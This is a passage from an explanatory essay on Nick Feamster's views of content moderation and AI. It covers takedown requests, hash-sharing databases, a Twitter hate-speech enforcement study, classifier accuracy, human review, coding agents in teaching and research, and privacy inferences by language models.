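Platforms also remove posts because people complain about them. At the Berlin workshop, Feamster learned that large campaigns of complaints can target oppressed groups such as Rohingya Muslims. Platforms tend to remove the posts to be safe, and restoring them is slow. He suspected that some of these campaigns were automated, but nobody at the workshop knew. He also cited an article reporting that the share of Israel's removal requests that Facebook granted had risen from 50% to 95% in a year. He found this troubling, but the percentages don't show whether Facebook was giving in more easily or Israel was choosing its requests better.

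The evidence about copyright complaints is better. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Rose cited a study of more than 108 million takedown requests. The researchers considered about 30% of them potentially problematic and 4.5 million fundamentally flawed. A filter built from such requests would repeat their mistakes on every later upload.

Feamster had a similar worry about the Shared Industry Hash Database. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft had formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and they used the database to share hashes of unwanted content. He found almost nothing about it except a few of the companies' own blog posts. Outsiders could not audit it, and removing something listed by mistake looked nearly impossible. Smaller companies could not check uploads against it, although they might face the same liability.

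A shared list also spreads the problem of context from one platform to several. A video of an atrocity has the same hash whether the killers post it to recruit followers or a human rights group posts it as evidence. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote in 2026 that it had worked with Witness and the Syrian Archive to document the loss of such evidence, and it quoted Human Rights Watch's warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing.

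### Counting removals from outside

Researchers can collect spam themselves or get samples from an ISP, but Feamster wrote that the posts, classifiers and decisions involved in moderation are all "under lock and key." He proposed measuring removals from outside the platforms for a well-defined topic or group, and suggested starting from Politwoops, a site that records tweets politicians have deleted.

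Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this on a far larger scale in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, saved about ten minutes after posting. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet under Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, they checked which tweets were still online.

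Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. After allowing for other differences between tweets and their authors, the researchers found that hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points. The main language sample contained only 706 hateful tweets, so the researchers could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as that for scams. Feamster had feared that platforms would remove too much. Hate speech mostly stayed up on Twitter in 2022, but the platform could still have wrongly removed many other posts.

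The study also bears on his prediction about SESTA. German law at the time threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal content, yet Twitter removed no more hate speech in German than in other languages, so liability does not automatically make a platform remove more. The comparison is rough, because it would have missed differences smaller than about 18 points, and Germany had mainly fined companies for reporting and procedural failures.

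Users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Account suspensions are certainly Twitter's doing, but they explain the loss of only 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues chose 2022 because Twitter still gave researchers enough data then for an audit of this size, so even measurement from outside can depend on the company's cooperation.

### Does context defeat automation?

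In 2017 Feamster wrote that content filters had "no hope of classifying context". Six months later he said only that algorithms have much more difficulty with context. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can at least attempt to classify it, since they can process a whole conversation and a written rule.

Tonneau and colleagues tested conventional classifiers and GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, on their labelled tweets. They measured recall, the share of hateful tweets that a system catches, and precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. No conventional classifier had both high recall and high precision at any setting. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision, so a platform that let it delete tweets would have deleted mostly tweets that weren't hateful.

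This is partly because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, even the hypothetical classifier above would be right about only 22% of the tweets it flagged. The conventional classifiers' mistakes also fit Feamster's account. They often flagged tweets that were crude but did not attack a protected group, and tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. When the researchers searched the full day's tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group, only five of the 90 matches were real cases of violent hate.

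This is strong evidence against removing posts automatically, but weaker evidence that software cannot handle context, because GPT-5.1 saw each tweet alone, with a short definition of hate speech, and had to answer yes or no. The result shows little about how a newer model would do with the whole thread and the author's earlier posts. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also reports that language-model moderators miss subtle hate speech and implicit bias on benchmark datasets. But according to research that *HateBuffer* (2025) reviews, testing on crowdsourced data can greatly overstate what moderation models can do in real use.

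Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement about what is hateful, since the human annotators agreed only moderately. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, warns against confusing "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem", because people can agree on whether a picture shows a dog, but well-meaning groups will define hate speech differently. A better model cannot settle those differences. Some context is also unavailable to both software and human moderators. An advertisement for sex may read the same whether or not somebody forced the person in it, so a human moderator would often be guessing too.

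Feamster had hoped to get around the problem as he had with spam, by looking at how posts spread and at the accounts behind them. The Twitter data gives some reason to doubt this approach. Suspended accounts that had posted scams or adult content had a median of 22 followers and were about nine months old. Accounts that had posted hate speech and stayed up had 275 followers and were more than two years old, much closer to ordinary users. But the researchers did not test the signals he found most promising, such as short reply times and repeated messages.

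### Does each country need its own classifier?

Feamster wrote that nobody could train a single classifier for general use because the law differs so much between jurisdictions, and that each would need its own. This was too strong even in 2018, since a platform can detect a post with one program and decide separately what to do about it in each place. In Feerst's example, one program can find copies of a mass shooting video everywhere, and the platform can then block them in Australia and leave them up in the United States, where they are legal.

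With a language model, a developer can also change the legal standard without training a new classifier. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for deciding whether German posts are criminal defamation. Its developers guided the model with retrieved examples and with instructions that included information about the relevant sections of the German Criminal Code. In principle, they could replace the German law and examples with Spanish ones and keep the same model.

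That does not make the model good at applying either law. The same paper reports that current systems only partly meet the thresholds in national law. Feamster was wrong about needing separate classifiers, but most of the separate work remains, because somebody still has to supply the law, collect examples that lawyers have labelled, and test the results country by country.

Even under a single rule, classifiers work better in some languages than in others. Tonneau and colleagues applied Twitter's policy throughout and scored the best conventional classifier for each language by average precision, which summarizes precision across all settings on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.08 for Arabic.

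### Will there always be a human in the loop?

Feamster concluded that "there will likely always be a human in the loop" and that software should help people work faster. *The Turn to Artificial Intelligence in Governing Communication Online* (Gollatz, Beer and Katzenbach, 2018), the report on the Berlin workshop, records a strong consensus on this among the participants. At the time, most large platforms said that software only flagged posts and that people made the final decision to remove them.

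If he meant that a person would approve each removal, his view was soon out of date. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress, in testimony that Feerst quotes, that AI, "and not a person", did more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech takedowns. That percentage covers only the hate speech Facebook removed. According to leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite, Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content that year. By 2026, EFF was calling automated moderation "the new norm".

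The claim has held up much better as advice. The classifiers that were too inaccurate to delete tweets were fairly good at ranking them, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, moderators would have to read roughly 32,000 to find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones. That is still a lot of reading, but a person makes each decision.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, with moderators first reviewing the tweets that scored highest for likely hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, it would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages, both below the maximum British fine of 10%.

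They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits, but the two are hard to separate. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the software was worse at Arabic, so better classifiers would reduce the cost of moderation. Hiring more moderators would also mean more people reading the platform's worst posts all day, often for little pay and with serious harm to their mental health. EFF criticizes automated moderation but considers its main benefit to be sparing people this work.

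## What does he say about AI hype, and about AI in research and teaching?

Searches for Feamster's Substack turned up none of his essays, so this account relies on a short summary of his views and on his research.

The undated summary from the University of Chicago's computer science department (UChicago CS) describes him as in favor of embracing AI for learning, creativity and productivity, but worried about over-reliance and the loss of critical thinking. He expects people to succeed, both in class and at work, through intuition, adaptability and the ability to use AI thoughtfully and skeptically. The wording is the department's, and the summary includes none of his reasons or examples.

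Feamster's views on AI hype are easier to document for 2017 and 2018, when he objected to inflated claims about automated filtering. He was criticizing claims about one task, so this doesn't conflict with his enthusiasm for AI as a tool.

### Learning to program with an agent

Over-reliance on AI is a pressing worry in programming courses, because AI agents can now do many of the exercises. With Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic launched in 2025, a user can describe a task in plain English and have working code within minutes. Brown University (2026) reports that its professors and students started working out, in a course that spring, what role such agents should play in teaching the basics of software development.

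Telling beginners to be skeptical doesn't help them much. Suppose a student asks an agent for a program that averages a list of numbers, and the program works on the three lists she tries. She won't think to try an empty list unless she knows it may make the program divide by zero, which people often learn by writing a program that crashes. The department's summary mentions the danger that someone who already programs well can lose the habit of checking, but a beginner who relies on an agent from the first week may never acquire it.

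A teacher could have students write code by hand before they use an agent, or have them repair faulty code that an agent wrote. The repair exercise is probably closer to the work students will later be paid to do. Both exercises would fit the summary of Feamster's position, but they would lead to very different courses.

### Quick answers to research questions

Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how Claude Code has changed the way he tries out ideas. Papailiopoulos used to put together a clumsy test himself or ask a student to run a short one, and they investigated further if the result was promising. Now he gets a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing time. He doesn't think anyone knows yet what this will mean for research in the long term.

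This is one researcher's experience of how fast the work goes, and he doesn't say how often the first answers are right. If the agent botches an experiment but the result looks good, the researcher will probably find the mistake when he goes deeper. He may never find a mistake that makes the result look bad, because he may drop the idea. A skeptical user therefore has reason to recheck some of the disappointing results too.

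Students may also lose a way to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. A doctoral student learns this by running a dozen short experiments, most of which fail. This judgment is presumably part of the intuition Feamster is said to value, and a professor who gives those experiments to an agent will have to find another way to teach it.

Feamster's own group has used language models to look for mistakes in router settings and built AI systems that generate artificial network traffic. This traffic can help train a classifier when real examples are scarce, but it can't show whether a particular link between Comcast and another network is congested.

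### What a model can infer about its users

Feamster also co-wrote *Beyond PII* (2025), a paper about personal facts that language models can infer even though users never state them. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name or address.) A model can repeat private details it memorized in training, but it can also infer them from ordinary conversation. If a user complains about missing the last tram after a night shift on the ward, a model might infer that they work in a hospital and narrow down the city.

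Many privacy tools look only for sensitive details in what people type, so they would let that message through. Feamster criticized privacy rules for ISPs for a similar reason in 2017.

The study also tested whether users could protect themselves by rewriting their text. Users tried a range of strategies that worked only partly, and ChatGPT's rewrites worked better. But a user who asks ChatGPT to disguise a message has already shown it the original. The help would be more useful from a model running on the user's own computer, or when the aim is to hide something from other readers.

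Feamster also co-wrote a 2025 comparison of language models' answers to mental health questions with those of human therapists. People who ask a model such questions give it a lot of information from which it can infer things about them.

Google has given him an award for a project on privacy weaknesses in language models and the outside services that connect to them, according to UChicago CS's *UChicago Researchers Receive Google Privacy Faculty Award for Research on AI Privacy*. He is working with his doctoral student Synthia Wang and two Google researchers, Nina Taft and Sai Teja Peddinti. The project resembles the outside collaborations he described in his clearinghouse post. Google may well want to find such weaknesses, but it also sells language models, and the announcement's example of one is from its competitor OpenAI.

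Blocking every inference would not suit all users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool that showed people what a model could infer from their own chat histories. When an inference made them uncomfortable, some wanted it corrected or removed because it was wrong or misleading. Others didn't mind an accurate inference existing but wanted to limit who else could use it. Rewriting messages can't help this second group, who want the model to understand them and the company to keep what it learns to itself. They would have to trust the company, because they can't see from the chat where an inference goes.
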